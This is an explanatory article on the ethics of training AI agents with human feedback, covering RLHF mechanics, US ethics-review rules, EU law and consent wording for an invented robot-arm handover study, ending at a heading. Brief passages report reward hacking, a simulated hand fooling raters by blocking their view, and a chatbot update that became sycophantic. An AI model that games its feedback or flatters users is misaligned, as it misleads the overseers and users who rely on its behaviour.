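# Studies in which people train an AI agent: consent, detection of hostile signals, audit logs and human override

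## How people train an agent, and what the four safeguards protect

An agent is a program or robot that learns how to choose its actions. Most agents learn from a score. A computer game provides one, but nobody has a good formula for scoring a comfortable handover or a helpful answer, so research teams turn to people, called participants. Participants rate what the agent does, compare two of its attempts, show it how to do the task or take over its controls. In some laboratories, sensors record their facial expressions or brain activity while the agent works. The best-known form of this training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) described it as the central method for tuning large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

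These studies can put two groups at risk. Participants may stand beside a moving machine or reveal more on camera than they intended. People outside the study may later have to deal with an agent that someone trained badly, by accident or on purpose. Four safeguards address these risks: informed consent, detection of careless or hostile signals, audit logs and human override. A signal here means any human input that changes the agent.

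An invented study serves as the example throughout. A research team wants a robot arm to hand objects to people. Thirty online participants each watch 200 pairs of video clips of the arm handing over objects and pick the better handover in each pair, giving the team 6,000 comparisons. The team uses these comparisons to shape the arm's behaviour. Ten more participants then work with the real arm in a laboratory, where they rate its handovers or take control of it while a camera tracks their facial expressions. All forty are participants, whether or not they legally count as human subjects.

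The set-up closely resembles a real study, *Learning Dynamic Robot-to-Human Object Handover from Human Feedback* (Kupcsik, Hsu and Lee, 2016), in which a robot arm learned to hand over a water bottle from the feedback of the people who took it. Forty participants is a lot for an academic study, though. The studies that Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues surveyed in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback* generally used fewer than 20.

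### The training loop

Training is a repeating cycle that starts when the agent acts. The arm attempts some handovers under its current policy, the rule it uses to choose its actions. The first policy may be random, or an engineer may have tuned it by hand. Kupcsik and colleagues tuned theirs by hand, making the grip cautious enough that the arm would not drop the bottle even before training.

Next a participant sends a signal, for instance by picking the better of two clips. The learner, the part of the software that turns signals into changes, then updates the agent. Most current methods do this in two stages. The learner first fits a reward model, a second model that predicts from the signals so far how well people would like any given behaviour. It then adjusts the policy so that the arm's behaviour scores well with the reward model. The arm now moves differently, so the team has new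 clips to show, and the cycle repeats.

The reward model is needed because an agent may need thousands of hours of practice, which is too much for people to grade. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the paper that made the present method popular, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used human judgements on less than 1% of what their agents did. For a set of simulated robots, they asked a person 700 questions. Their contractors saw clips of one to two seconds and took three to five seconds on average to answer. At that pace, an online participant in the invented study would finish all 200 comparisons in 10 to 17 minutes, which is very little time in which to influence a machine that other people will stand next to.

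Christiano and colleagues collected people's answers and fitted the reward model to them while the agent kept practising. This saves time, but it means the timing of the answers matters as well as their content. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that on one of the 2017 tasks, a single labeller who departed from the usual schedule disrupted the training.

Kupcsik and colleagues worked in rounds, which makes the effect of the loop easier to see. They collected 40 handovers before the first update and 10 before each later one. Over five separate runs, the expected score rose from 6.8 to about 8 on a ten-point scale. The arm became more yielding (its rotational stiffness fell from 2.75 to 1.29 newton-metres per radian), so the bottle turned easily with the hand that took it. This is decent evidence that the loop works, but the team used one bottle and a small number of people, and the score is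 the reward model's estimate, fitted to the same people's verdicts.

That second reservation applies to the whole method, because the loop pushes the agent towards whatever participants approve of, and they can only approve of what they see. Casper and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that people judged from flat images. It learned to move into the viewer's line of sight to the object, where it looked as if it was reaching for it, and the raters could not tell this from real reaching. The thirty online participants in the invented study also see the arm on a flat screen, and they cannot feel how hard it grips.

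### Kinds of signal

Reviews divide the field in different ways. *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (Lindner and El-Assady, 2022) separates signals that instruct the agent from signals that evaluate it, and puts teamwork in its own category. *Implementation of Human-AI Interaction in Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses five groups, including one for systems in which human and machine share control. Sorting signals by what the participant does is more useful for protecting people, because it determines what they can know about, refuse or fake.

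A rating scores one piece of behaviour. The people who took the bottle from Kupcsik's robot arm could rate the handover from 1 to 10. They mostly gave ratings when it was very good or very bad, which suggests that the middle of such a scale is hard to use.

In a comparison, a person judges only which of two attempts is better. This is usually the easier judgment, so the online half of the invented study relies on it. Christiano and colleagues also let people answer that two clips were equally good or that they could not compare them. If people could not compare a pair, the team left it out of the data.

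In a demonstration, a person performs the task and the agent learns from the recording. For *Learning-based Dynamic Robot-to-Human Handover*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) recorded 1,000 handovers between people in which the receiver was moving. Their robot planned its path from the recordings that best matched what its receiver was doing. They then used comparisons between real handovers to tune the robot's other settings, including how hard a person must pull before the gripper lets go. If that force is too low, the robot drops the object early, and if it is too high, the person has to struggle to take it.

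A takeover is a period when a person controls the agent. In the laboratory, a participant who sees the robot arm coming in too fast might grab it and guide it down more slowly. Lindner and El-Assady don't give takeovers a separate heading, but they list two similar actions, physically correcting a robot and shutting it off. Override is more complicated to design because a takeover protects someone in the moment and can also serve as training data afterwards.

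Implicit signals are the ones a participant does not deliberately send. The main point for participants is that these signals are harder to withhold than a button press. In the invented study, the camera turns a wince into a low score. Kaufmann and colleagues mention gestures, tone of voice and hesitation before an answer as possible sources, and warn that such cues vary from person to person and are hard to tie to the event that caused them. Brain activity is another source. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) describes software that decoded neural responses into rewards for a simulated arm, which had to pick up objects and place them without hitting obstacles. The resulting policy clearly beat one trained on sparse rewards and did about as well as one trained on a dense, hand-designed score. Because the arm was simulated, the result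 doesn't show how well the method would work with someone who is nervous about a real one.

### How comparisons become scores

A comparison gives only an order, and the policy needs numbers to aim at. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise contests into a ranking. Write r_A for the score that the reward model gives clip A, and r_B for the score of clip B. Then:

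P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1+exp(-(r_A - r_B)))

The probability is one half when the scores are equal and rises towards 1 as A's lead grows. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins. Kupcsik's and Kim's teams used a similar formula, with the bell curve in place of the exponential.

Suppose participants prefer handover A to handover B 80% of the time. The odds are then 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1. In the formula, the odds equal exp(r_A - r_B), so the gap in scores is ln 4, about 1.39. Doubling the gap to 2.77 squares the odds to 16 to 1, a preference of about 94%.

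In practice the learner works in the other direction, from answers to scores. It starts with arbitrary scores, computes how probable they make the participants' actual answers, and adjusts the reward model until those answers are as probable as it can make them. Because the model scores the content of a clip (where the arm was, how it moved), it can also score handovers that no participant saw. This is why the model is useful, and also why a bad answer about one pair of clips can affect the scores of many others.

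The predicted choices depend only on the gap between scores, so scores of 0 and 1.39 predict the same choices as scores of 10 and 11.39. A high score therefore means people would probably prefer this handover to others like the ones they saw. It does not mean the handover is safe, because even if every clip in the study shows a dangerous grip, one of them will still get the highest score.

The formula also needs to allow for human error. It implies that people almost never choose wrongly when the gap is large, but real people misclick at any gap. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that an answer was purely random. Under that assumption, the predicted preference can never exceed 95%, and the same 80% in the data corresponds to underlying odds of 5 to 1 and a gap of ln 5, about 1.61. So what the agent learns from the same answers depends on how careful the researchers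 assume the participants are.

A harder problem, which better arithmetic will not fix, is that a single score per clip can't show whether people disagree with each other or are each unsure. Suppose all thirty online participants compare a slow handover with a fast one. Twenty-four would choose the slow one every time, and six would always choose the fast one. The pooled answers split 80 to 20, which gives a gap of 1.39 between the scores. The gap would be the same if all thirty were unsure and each had an 80% chance of choosing the slow one. The scores also don't show whether the six sincerely had different needs or wanted to spoil the result.

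### Why this is not a survey

The online half of the invented study looks like any other web survey, but its questions are not fixed in advance. As Kaufmann and colleagues explain, the agent generates the material for the questions as it learns, and the software selects a fraction of it to show. Early answers shape later questions, so nobody can give participants or a review board the full list before the study starts.

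People's answers also have a lasting effect on the agent. Before each update, Kupcsik and colleagues re-estimated the scores of all the handovers so far, so feedback on the first handover still had some influence on the final policy. In the invented study, each online participant supplies a thirtieth of the comparisons, and what the arm learns from them remains in the policy after the participant closes the browser.

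After training, the agent acts on other people. *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Retzlaff, Das and colleagues, 2024) divides the work into development, learning, evaluation and deployment. People involved in deployment may have had no part in the earlier phases, and their needs can differ. In *Maximising Coefficiency of Human-Robot Handovers through Reinforcement Learning* (2023), twelve people took a mug from a robot. The paper notes that the distance a person finds comfortable depends on how menacing and how smooth the robot's motion seems to them. A robot arm that suits ten volunteers may well come too close for another person's comfort.

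Chatbots offer an example on a much larger scale. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made the model behind ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have contributed to the problem along with other changes. In a passage that Willison (2025) quoted, the company said it believed the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal. This was an early assessment of several changes made at once, so it does not establish that the ratings were at fault, but it does show how some users' ratings can affect the responses that others receive.

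Participants can feel the effects before the session ends. Kupcsik's robot arm tried some settings that released the bottle slowly, leaving the person pulling at it for a second or two. The effects can also be mental. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports an experiment in which fifty people worked with a biased AI system that they believed was another human. Their own rate of "more sad" judgements rose from 50.5% in the first block to 55.28% in the last. This is a small shift on a narrow task, and I would not generalise it to robot arms, but filling in a survey does not normally change a person's judgements in this way.

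People can behave differently when they know they are training something. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, ran five experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. People who believed that their choices would train an AI refused unfair splits more often, even though this cost them money. According to WashU Arts & Sciences, the researchers' own faculty, each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, and the change persisted after they learned that their choices no longer trained anything. So the signals in such a study partly reflect what people want to teach the agent, and teaching it may also change how they behave afterwards.

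### What each safeguard protects

Informed consent protects participants' control over what they contribute. It means the ten people in the laboratory know before they start that the arm will learn from their faces as well as their ratings. Detecting careless or hostile signals protects the people who will later take objects from the arm, and the honest participants whose answers bad signals would otherwise distort. An audit log records who or what changed the agent, when and how. The research team can use it to trace a change in behaviour to its cause, which protects anyone the arm harms and anyone wrongly blamed for it. Human override protects whoever is within the arm's reach at that moment by letting a person stop it, replace its action or halt its learning.

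## Deciding whether a study needs ethics review

Before recruiting anyone, a research team has to find out whether an ethics board, a committee that checks research on people, must review its plans. American universities usually call theirs an institutional review board (IRB). For most of them, whether a study needs review depends on federal regulations known as the Common Rule. The team has to work out whether its project is research, then whether anyone in it is a human subject, and then whether an exemption applies. The second step is rarely hard in medical research, because patients are easy to tell apart from laboratory staff. It is harder when people train an agent, because someone paid to compare 200 pairs of clips is doing a job that a member of the team could have done.

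### Research and human subjects

Under the Common Rule, research is a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A study clearly meets this definition if the team wants to publish a new way of training robots to hand over objects. It is less clear whether a study does if the team only wants its own product to work, and some people have argued that collecting data just to train or check an algorithm is not research.

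The main official advice on this point is SACHRP's *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022). SACHRP, the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections, was a panel of volunteer experts that advised the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). It accepted the argument for an algorithm that will never leave its original dataset. But it compared a tool meant for a broader community, or for data not yet collected, to a new diagnostic test, which developers must also try out on a sample of the people it is for. It wanted the same degree of oversight for both. By that standard, training a robot arm that strangers will use is research even if nobody writes a paper about it.

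A living person is a human subject if a researcher obtains information about them by intervening or interacting with them, and then uses, studies or analyses it. They are also a human subject if a researcher obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates identifiable private information about them, even without meeting them.

*Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (Kaushik, Lipton and London, 2023) examines these terms. An intervention is a physical procedure, such as drawing blood, or a change researchers make to the person or their surroundings. Interaction is broader and needs only communication or contact. "Use" is likewise broader than "study" or "analyse". Someone who labels pictures over the internet fits the broadest combination, interaction plus use, and a volunteer in a drug trial fits the narrowest, intervention plus analysis. People who train agents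 can fall anywhere between the two.

### The exemption for harmless tasks

A project with human subjects can still be exempt from most of the Common Rule. The exemption that best fits agent training is 45 CFR 46.104(d)(3), which covers "benign behavioral interventions". The subjects must be adults who agree beforehand. The intervention must be brief, harmless and painless, and the researchers may collect information only through spoken or written answers, data entry or audiovisual recording.

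The team must also meet a privacy condition, which it can do in one of three ways. It can record the answers so that nobody can readily tell who gave them. It can show that a leak would not reasonably expose anyone to legal liability or damage their finances, job prospects, education or reputation. Or it can keep identifiable records if an IRB conducts a limited review of how it protects them.

SACHRP explained this exemption in earlier advice, published by HHS (2017), with ten questions and nine worked examples. People who know that a computer task will collect research data, and choose to do it anyway, may count as having agreed. Boredom and the stress of a timed test are acceptable, but a simulated dating app that rejects every student who tries it is not, because many of them would feel humiliated. The researcher must also have no reason to think that participants will find the material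 offensive. A team that trains a chatbot may have trouble meeting this condition, because a half-trained chatbot may produce replies that nobody on the team has read.

"Brief" means a few minutes to a few hours, all on one day. Data collection can last longer unless it is intertwined with the intervention, in which case the whole activity must be brief. In agent training the two are nearly always intertwined, because each answer helps determine what the participant sees next. A team that asks people back for a second day of training should therefore not count on the exemption.

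This exemption does not cover sensors on the body, even when the risk is very low. SACHRP's examples were blood pressure monitors, activity trackers and electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Fitbit readings do not qualify because the device, not the person, enters the data. A study that trains an agent from EEG signals therefore cannot use this exemption.

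SACHRP treats cameras more leniently. In one of its examples, people rest their chins in front of a monitor and look at photographs of faces while a digital camera records their eye movements. SACHRP considered this study exempt. It took the same view of a study that filmed adults reading aloud and rated their tone of voice, although some groups of readers would need the limited privacy review. Whether a study is exempt thus depends more on the equipment than on how much it reveals, since a film of someone's face can easily reveal more than a step count. None of SACHRP's examples involves software that reads emotions from a face, so a team that plans to use such software should ask its own board.

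Kaushik and colleagues rightly warn that researchers cannot declare their own work exempt, but their claim that an IRB must certify the exemption looks too strong. According to SACHRP, a board has to be involved only when the team relies on the limited privacy review. Otherwise, an institution can let someone else decide, such as its research office staff. The team should send that office a short description of the study and wait for a written answer. This usually takes less time and work than a full review, and some studies that narrowly miss the exemption can still get a faster "expedited" review.

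### Information about people and information from them

All of this assumes that the study has a human subject, which the definition describes as someone "about whom" researchers obtain information. When a participant picks the left-hand clip, the team learns something from the participant, but it is disputed whether the choice also counts as information about them.

The dispute arose over crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks through online platforms. Some cases are easy. In an earlier experiment by Kaushik and other colleagues, crowdworkers earned $0.15 for each question they wrote about a passage, and one group could earn another $0.15 for each question that fooled an AI model. The researchers compared the two groups' questions to see how the set-up had changed the workers' behaviour, so the workers were clearly human subjects. At the other extreme, crowdworkers mark the nouns and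 verbs in a text and a team trains a model on their labels. The team may hold information about these workers to pay them, but its findings are about language.

Kaushik and colleagues argue that the classification of work like labeling nouns and verbs should depend on the task, not on who performs it. Researchers often do such work themselves when the dataset is small. For example, one team paid crowdworkers to highlight the passages that justified a label, while another team did its own highlighting. By this argument, the crowdworkers and the researchers are either all human subjects or all part of the research team.

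The symmetry alone doesn't settle whether both groups are human subjects or neither is. The paper adds that researchers who label their own data do not seem to be experimenting on themselves, because their labels help build the research tools and are not the evidence being studied. If supplying useful information were enough to make someone a human subject, every member of every laboratory would be one, since colleagues exchange such information all the time. Kaushik and colleagues call that result absurd and conclude that these crowdworkers are assisting the research team rather than serving as its subjects.

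They also argue that a contract can change what someone is owed without changing whether the activity is work. This is their reply to the possible objection that union members and non-members may have different protections while doing identical work, which seems to show that the person matters after all.

Others read the rule more broadly. According to Kaushik and colleagues, Shmueli and colleagues suggested in 2021 that all crowdwork for machine learning is human subjects research, and some boards seem to agree. Loyola University's board told researchers that a project was human subjects research if they would publish the data and their methods involved direct or indirect interaction with participants, such as surveys. Whittier College's board, by contrast, advised that interviews about things, products or policies may not count as human subjects research, such as asking students about cafeteria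 menus. A study of robot handovers could easily need review at one of these institutions but not the other.

In its 2022 advice, SACHRP said it believed the rule's drafters never meant researchers to ask whether private, identifiable information was really "about" the person. Under an earlier version, which HHS published in July 2022, people should count as human subjects if AI research involves such information concerning them. This probably covers recordings of participants' faces, but it leaves open how to treat a file of anonymous comparisons.

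The symmetry argument is persuasive for tasks with a right answer, such as labeling nouns, where it makes little difference whether a crowdworker or a professor does the work. It is much weaker for preferences. If three engineers replaced the thirty online participants, the arm might learn a different handover, because engineers who know how the gripper works may not mind a fast approach. The team wants the participants' own reactions, which are information about the participants as well as the clips.

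Under the narrow reading, crowdworkers who are not human subjects could still be protected, since Kaushik and colleagues want employment and workplace law to cover them. That is reasonable in principle, but their paper lists low pay among the standing complaints about crowdwork, so these laws have evidently not protected crowdworkers very well.

Shmueli and colleagues found 703 crowdwork papers at the leading language technology conferences from 2015 to 2020, and only 14, about 2%, mentioned review by an institutional review board (IRB) or an exemption. The other 689 didn't necessarily break the rules, because some teams may have had a review without mentioning it and others may not have needed one. Customs vary by field, and researchers in human-computer interaction commonly go to the board before they collect any labels. The count is now old, and it leaves out the paid feedback used to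 train today's chatbots.

### Splitting collection from analysis

The distinction between "about" and "from" creates a loophole that lets researchers avoid review without changing anything that happens to participants. When researchers gather information by interacting with people, their study meets the definition only if they also use, study or analyse information about those people. Suppose one team collects data from crowdworkers, uses only the part that is not about them, and releases everything with anonymous worker numbers. A different team, which has never interacted with the workers and can't identify them, then analyses their behaviour. The two teams might not need review, although a single team doing both jobs would.

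This has happened, and not necessarily because anyone wanted to avoid a review board. Several groups released question-and-answer datasets with anonymous worker numbers. Geva and colleagues later used these datasets to show that models trained on one set of workers' writing did not generalize to another set's. They also trained models to predict which worker had written a given text.

Anonymity limits the harm that a dataset can do later, but it does not change how the team that collected the data treated the workers. That treatment matters most when the task is unpleasant. Kaushik and colleagues describe a project in which crowdworkers tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The researchers also sorted the offensive language that people had used, and someone could later use the data to infer which workers were inclined to use such language or were good at it.

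They propose adding "releases" to the definition, so that it covers a researcher who "uses, studies, analyzes, or releases" the information. A team that planned to publish a dataset that others could use to study the workers would then need approval before collecting the data. Later users would not need approval as long as they did not try to identify anyone.

The extra word would not stop a team that keeps its data private and files separate plans for collecting and analysing it. For that case, Kaushik and colleagues suggest that boards review a whole portfolio of related studies together. They accept that this requires researchers to predict their research questions, which machine learning teams often can't do. This is especially difficult when an agent is learning, because a team may think of studying its participants only after the agent starts to behave oddly.

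### Compliant but not well protected

A team that follows every step may still protect people poorly. SACHRP concluded in 2022 that much AI research is "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective" of its participants. The exemptions date from before AI research became common, and several rest on the assumption that removing names makes data anonymous. By combining datasets, researchers can now often identify people or infer things they never disclosed. The committee was giving its expert judgement rather than counting people harmed, and it had mainly medical records and social media posts in mind. Its point about identity applies equally to recordings of participants.

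Another of SACHRP's criticisms matters more for trained agents. It concerns the rule that a board weighing risks against benefits may not consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces. SACHRP expected most boards to read this as ruling out harms to whole groups. A board can therefore ask whether a robot arm might hurt people in the laboratory, but it will probably not count the risk to a customer who takes a cup from the finished robot. Possible benefits to other people do count, and SACHRP pointed out that this imbalance favours AI research, because its most serious harms tend to fall on groups.

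HHS terminated SACHRP effective March 31, 2025, so no committee remains to take these criticisms further. Bourque and Hesse (2025), in *HHS Cuts Impacting Human Subject Research*, note that SACHRP had existed since 2003 and list AI among its recent subjects. According to Scientific American's *Key U.S. science panels are being axed*, HHS disbanded 77 advisory boards in 2025, more than a quarter of its total, compared with two in the 2024 fiscal year.

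The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the part of HHS that enforces the rules, has shrunk as well. The advocacy group Public Citizen says it has about 10 staff, down from about 40 at full strength. SACHRP's advice is still online and boards can follow it, but the committee has no members left to update it for newer kinds of AI research.

### Who is left outside

The Common Rule binds only institutions that take federal money for research or have agreed to follow it. They make that commitment in a federalwide assurance, a document they file with OHRP. There were 12,533 active assurances in February 2025, according to OHRP's *Federalwide Assurance (FWA) Form*, a statement explaining changes the office proposed.

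The most important change was to remove a box that US institutions could tick on the form to apply the Common Rule to all their non-exempt research on people, whoever paid for it. If an institution ticked the box, OHRP could investigate its privately funded studies as well as its federally funded ones. OHRP's *July Newsletter* (2025) listed the removal among four planned changes. Institutions would also no longer have to state their ethical principles or name a particular IRB, and those outside the United States would not have to say which procedural standards they follow. OHRP presented the changes as a way to reduce paperwork, and estimated that an application would take 20 minutes instead of 30.

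The office scheduled the switch for March 2026, and by late April HHS had announced that the new form was live. OHRP's *FWA Form to 2029* covers only research that a federal department or agency under the Common Rule conducts or supports.

A university can still apply the same standards to all its research by its own policy, so many participants may notice no difference. If something goes wrong in a privately funded study, however, oversight will mostly be left to the university itself. One commenter on the plan warned that removing the box would change which research is protected under state law in some states, including Virginia. OHRP acknowledged that the change might affect state laws and said it had delayed it to give institutions time to talk to their legislatures.

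Companies are the largest gap in ethics review. The Common Rule does not require a firm to use an IRB if it trains an agent with its own money and has not agreed to follow the rule. Other laws may still apply, such as the rules on testing medical devices. But a company can pay thousands of people to compare a chatbot's answers, or learn from its customers' ratings, without any outside committee reviewing what it asks of them. Some firms may choose to hold their own reviews, but how well these protect participants depends on how seriously the firm takes them.

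### The European Union

European law depends less on whether someone counts as a human subject. The General Data Protection Regulation covers personal data whether a university or a company collects it, although it eases some duties for scientific research. The EU's AI Act covers the agent. Ethics review depends largely on national law and the institution.

Article 2 of the AI Act excludes systems that people develop and use solely for scientific research and development. It also excludes research, testing and development on any AI system before it reaches the market or enters service. This second exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. A team that trains a robot arm in its laboratory is therefore generally outside the Act, but the Act may apply if the team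 moves the arm to a café to see how customers get on with it.

Article 60 sets conditions for these trials when they involve certain high-risk systems. The provider must submit a testing plan to a national authority and get its approval, though in some countries the plan counts as approved if the authority doesn't respond within thirty days. A trial can last up to six months and can be extended once for another six. Article 61 requires participants' informed consent, and they can leave at any time without giving a reason. These rules don't replace any ethics review that other laws require.

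The provider must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. That makes sense for software that ranks job applicants. With a robot, being able to stop it in time matters more, because nobody can reverse a handover that has already hurt someone's wrist.

### Classifying the invented study

Suppose the team works at an American university and has a federal grant. The project counts as research because the team wants a method that works for people other than its forty participants.

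The thirty online participants are better classified as human subjects, because the team wants to know what ordinary people prefer and will probably study how they disagree. This is debatable, since Kaushik and colleagues could argue that the participants are only helping with comparisons of clips that the team could make itself. Treating them as human subjects adds little work for the team, because the online half of the study should be exempt. The participants are adults who agree in advance, enter their answers on a computer and finish in 10 to 17 minutes, and a leak of their opinions about robot handovers would hardly damage anyone's reputation.

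Small changes to the plan could alter that answer:

| If the team also... | ...then the online half |
|---|---|
| asks participants to wear an activity tracker | loses the exemption, because a device would be entering data |
| films them through their webcams | may stay exempt, but they are now much more clearly human subjects |
| asks them back the next day for more comparisons | probably loses the exemption, because the training is no longer brief |
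| recruits a 16-year-old | loses the exemption, which is for adults only |
| publishes a comparison of careful and careless participants | is human subjects research even on the narrow reading |
| releases the 6,000 comparisons with anonymous participant numbers | needs nothing more today, but would need approval under the proposed amendment |

The ten people in the laboratory are clearly human subjects, because the team puts a moving machine in front of them, records their reactions and analyses their faces. The exemption might cover the camera, but it almost certainly does not cover the arm. SACHRP allowed only minor physical activity that adds no risk, and grabbing a moving robot arm exceeds that. The arm's sensors may also record how hard a person pulls, which is neither an answer nor a video recording. The board should therefore review this half of the study. It may use expedited review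 if it finds the risk minimal, which will depend on the arm's speed and grip strength.

By the symmetry argument, an engineer who tests the arm before the participants arrive is part of the research team and not a human subject, yet the arm can hit her just as hard. Her legal status affects who must review the study, but it doesn't justify giving her a worse stop button than the participants have.

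The team should send the online and laboratory halves of the study to the board in one application. The online participants' preferences will determine how the arm first moves towards the people in the laboratory, and a board that saw only the laboratory plan would not know where those movements came from. If the team later decides to study something new about its participants, it should also tell the board, since that can change the study's classification.

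People who take objects from the finished arm are not human subjects, because the team collects no information about them. The board will probably not weigh the risks to them, so the research team has to. If the arm keeps learning from them after the study ends, they become participants too, and the team has to decide again whether it is doing research.

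## Asking participants for consent

Informed consent means a person agrees to take part after learning what that involves, and can refuse without losing anything. Most consent forms describe what will happen to the participant during the session, but people who train an agent also need to know what will happen to the agent afterwards.

### What US rules require

For research under the Common Rule, the requirements are in section 46.116 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2019). The team must get consent before the study starts, use language people understand and give them time to think and ask questions. The form has to open with a short account of the main reasons for and against joining. It cannot ask anyone to waive their legal rights or excuse the researchers from liability for negligence. The team must also tell each person:

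- that the study is research, what it is for, how long it takes, what will happen and which procedures are experimental
- any risks or discomforts the team can reasonably foresee
- any benefits that they or others can reasonably expect
- any other procedures or treatments that might suit them better
- how far the team will keep their records confidential
- if the risk is more than minimal, whether they can get compensation or medical treatment for an injury
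- whom to contact with questions or after an injury
- that they can refuse or stop at any time without penalty
- whether the team might remove names from their data and reuse or share it without asking again

Nine more elements apply where appropriate, and some are relevant to agent training. The team may need to warn people that the study could carry risks nobody can yet foresee, explain when it might end their participation without their agreement, and promise to tell them about new findings that could change their minds about taking part. That promise matters more here than in a survey because the agent changes during the study. If the robot arm starts to approach faster after its third update, the team should tell people who agreed to work with the slower version before their next handover.

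Other consent requirements clearly come from medicine. Researchers must tell participants, where relevant, that their blood or tissue samples may be used for profit, but they don't have to say the same about ratings, even if a company plans to sell the robot the participants trained. An ethics board can fill this gap. Under the current text in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations, a board may require extra information that would meaningfully add to participants' protection.

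The ten laboratory participants should get all of this. Two sentences might legally be enough for the thirty online participants, whose half of the study is probably exempt. They should still get a fuller explanation, because their choices will affect how a machine moves near other people.

### What agent training adds

A team should first list every signal it captures, including data it collects for purposes other than training the agent, such as checking attention. Participants know that they are pressing buttons, but may not realise that the software times their answers or that a robot arm measures how hard they pull it.

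Before consenting, participants need to know that their answers change the agent's behaviour, that the change may be for the worse, and that agents sometimes learn to win approval without doing the task better. They should also know who will use the trained agent, since someone who would gladly help a hospital might not want to help a weapons manufacturer.

Participants' training can keep influencing an agent after their data is deleted. A team might keep its promise to delete its recordings after three years but use the agent trained on them for ten. Researchers should tell participants this before they start, because withdrawing later may not undo what the agent has learned.

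Finally, participants need to know whether the team screens their answers, whether the screening affects their pay, what goes into the audit log and how to stop.

Telling participants all this can change the signals they give, as Treiman and colleagues' ultimatum game experiments suggest. But participants really are training an agent, so the consent form should be honest even though a team may worry that this will spoil its data. The team can report what participants knew so that readers can consider it when judging the results.

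### Sample wording for the handover study

The online participants could read the following before they begin, with contact details and the reuse statement added below it:

> In this research study, we are teaching a robot arm to hand objects to people. You will watch 200 pairs of short clips and choose the handover you prefer in each pair. This takes about 15 minutes, and we will pay you $5. Taking part is voluntary. Your choices and those of 29 other people will train the arm and affect how it moves near volunteers in our laboratory, and perhaps near other people later. Training can make the arm worse as well as better. We may share the trained software with other researchers, but we have no plans to sell it. We record your choices, how long each one takes and a participant number, but not your face, voice or screen. We also log which choices we used in each round of training. Some questions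 check whether people are attentive. If you seem not to be, we may leave out your choices, but we will still pay you in full. You are free to prefer a handover that most people would dislike. You can stop at any time by closing the page, and we will pay you for the part you have done. You can ask us to delete your choices, but we may not be able to remove what the arm has already learned from them.

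Paying everyone in full costs the team at most $150, even if all thirty participants click at random. Docking pay could do the study more harm than that, because people with unusual tastes would have a reason to guess what others like, and the team would lose information about their real preferences. Screening also flags some honest participants by mistake, and they shouldn't lose pay for it.

The laboratory form needs everything above, adapted to the session, and some further paragraphs:

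> The arm will hand you objects for about an hour. It may come too close, move too fast, grip for too long or drop something. You can stop it at any time with the red button beside you. We ask you never to put up with a movement you dislike to give us better data. You can also take hold of the arm and guide it. We record these movements and use them for training unless you ask us not to. If you agree, a camera will film your face and software will turn your expressions into scores that train the arm. You may find it hard to control what your face shows. If you say no to the filming, you can still take part for the same pay.

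The last paragraph should have its own yes and no boxes, with neither ticked in advance.

### Checking that people understand

A signature shows that someone reached the bottom of the page. The team can learn more by asking three questions before the first comparison:

1. What will we do with your choices? (We will use them to train an arm that moves near other people.)
2. Will your choices make the arm better? (Perhaps, but they could also make it worse.)
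3. If you ask us to delete your choices later, will the arm forget them? (Not necessarily.)

Each question should offer two or three plausible answers. When a participant answers a question wrong, the software should show the relevant paragraph again and let them retry. After a second wrong answer, they should be able to ask a researcher about it.

*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) investigated the misunderstanding behind the second question with 280 online participants. An agent had to collect the right balls on a grid and avoid lava. In each of five rounds, participants corrected its moves, and the software switched to whichever of several ready-made policies best matched their corrections. Most participants then watched the old and new policies side by side and chose one to keep. A control group got each update without being given a choice, and only 65% of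 those updates improved the agent's performance across a range of boards.

Some participants saw the two policies on the board they had just corrected. When the update had made the agent worse overall, they chose correctly only 42.0% of the time. Others saw a board where the two policies' scores differed most, and they chose correctly 72.7% of the time.

Solomon and colleagues concluded that people often assumed by default that an update had improved the agent. If so, they did this even though the researchers had told them that updates could make the agent worse. But an update can help on one board and hurt on most others, so someone who saw only the board where it helped may have had a good reason to keep it. Participants also rated the trained agent below themselves on average, which does not suggest blind faith in it.

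Either way, a warning sentence was not enough. The handover team could add a pair of clips that shows an early update making the arm worse. The team also shouldn't rely on asking people whether they understood. Participants who saw the same board agreed more strongly that the explanations showed how their feedback had changed the agent (5.06 against 4.55), but they were worse at spotting harmful updates.

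This experiment tested how well people judge updates, so it is only indirect evidence of how well they understand consent forms. Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) argue in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* that informed judgements about AI come more easily to people with technical knowledge, which most people lack. They also argue that people must be informed before they can consent, and must consent before they can have a real say in the outcome. By this account, a participant who misunderstood the consent form has not consented, even if they signed it.

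### Agreeing to later uses

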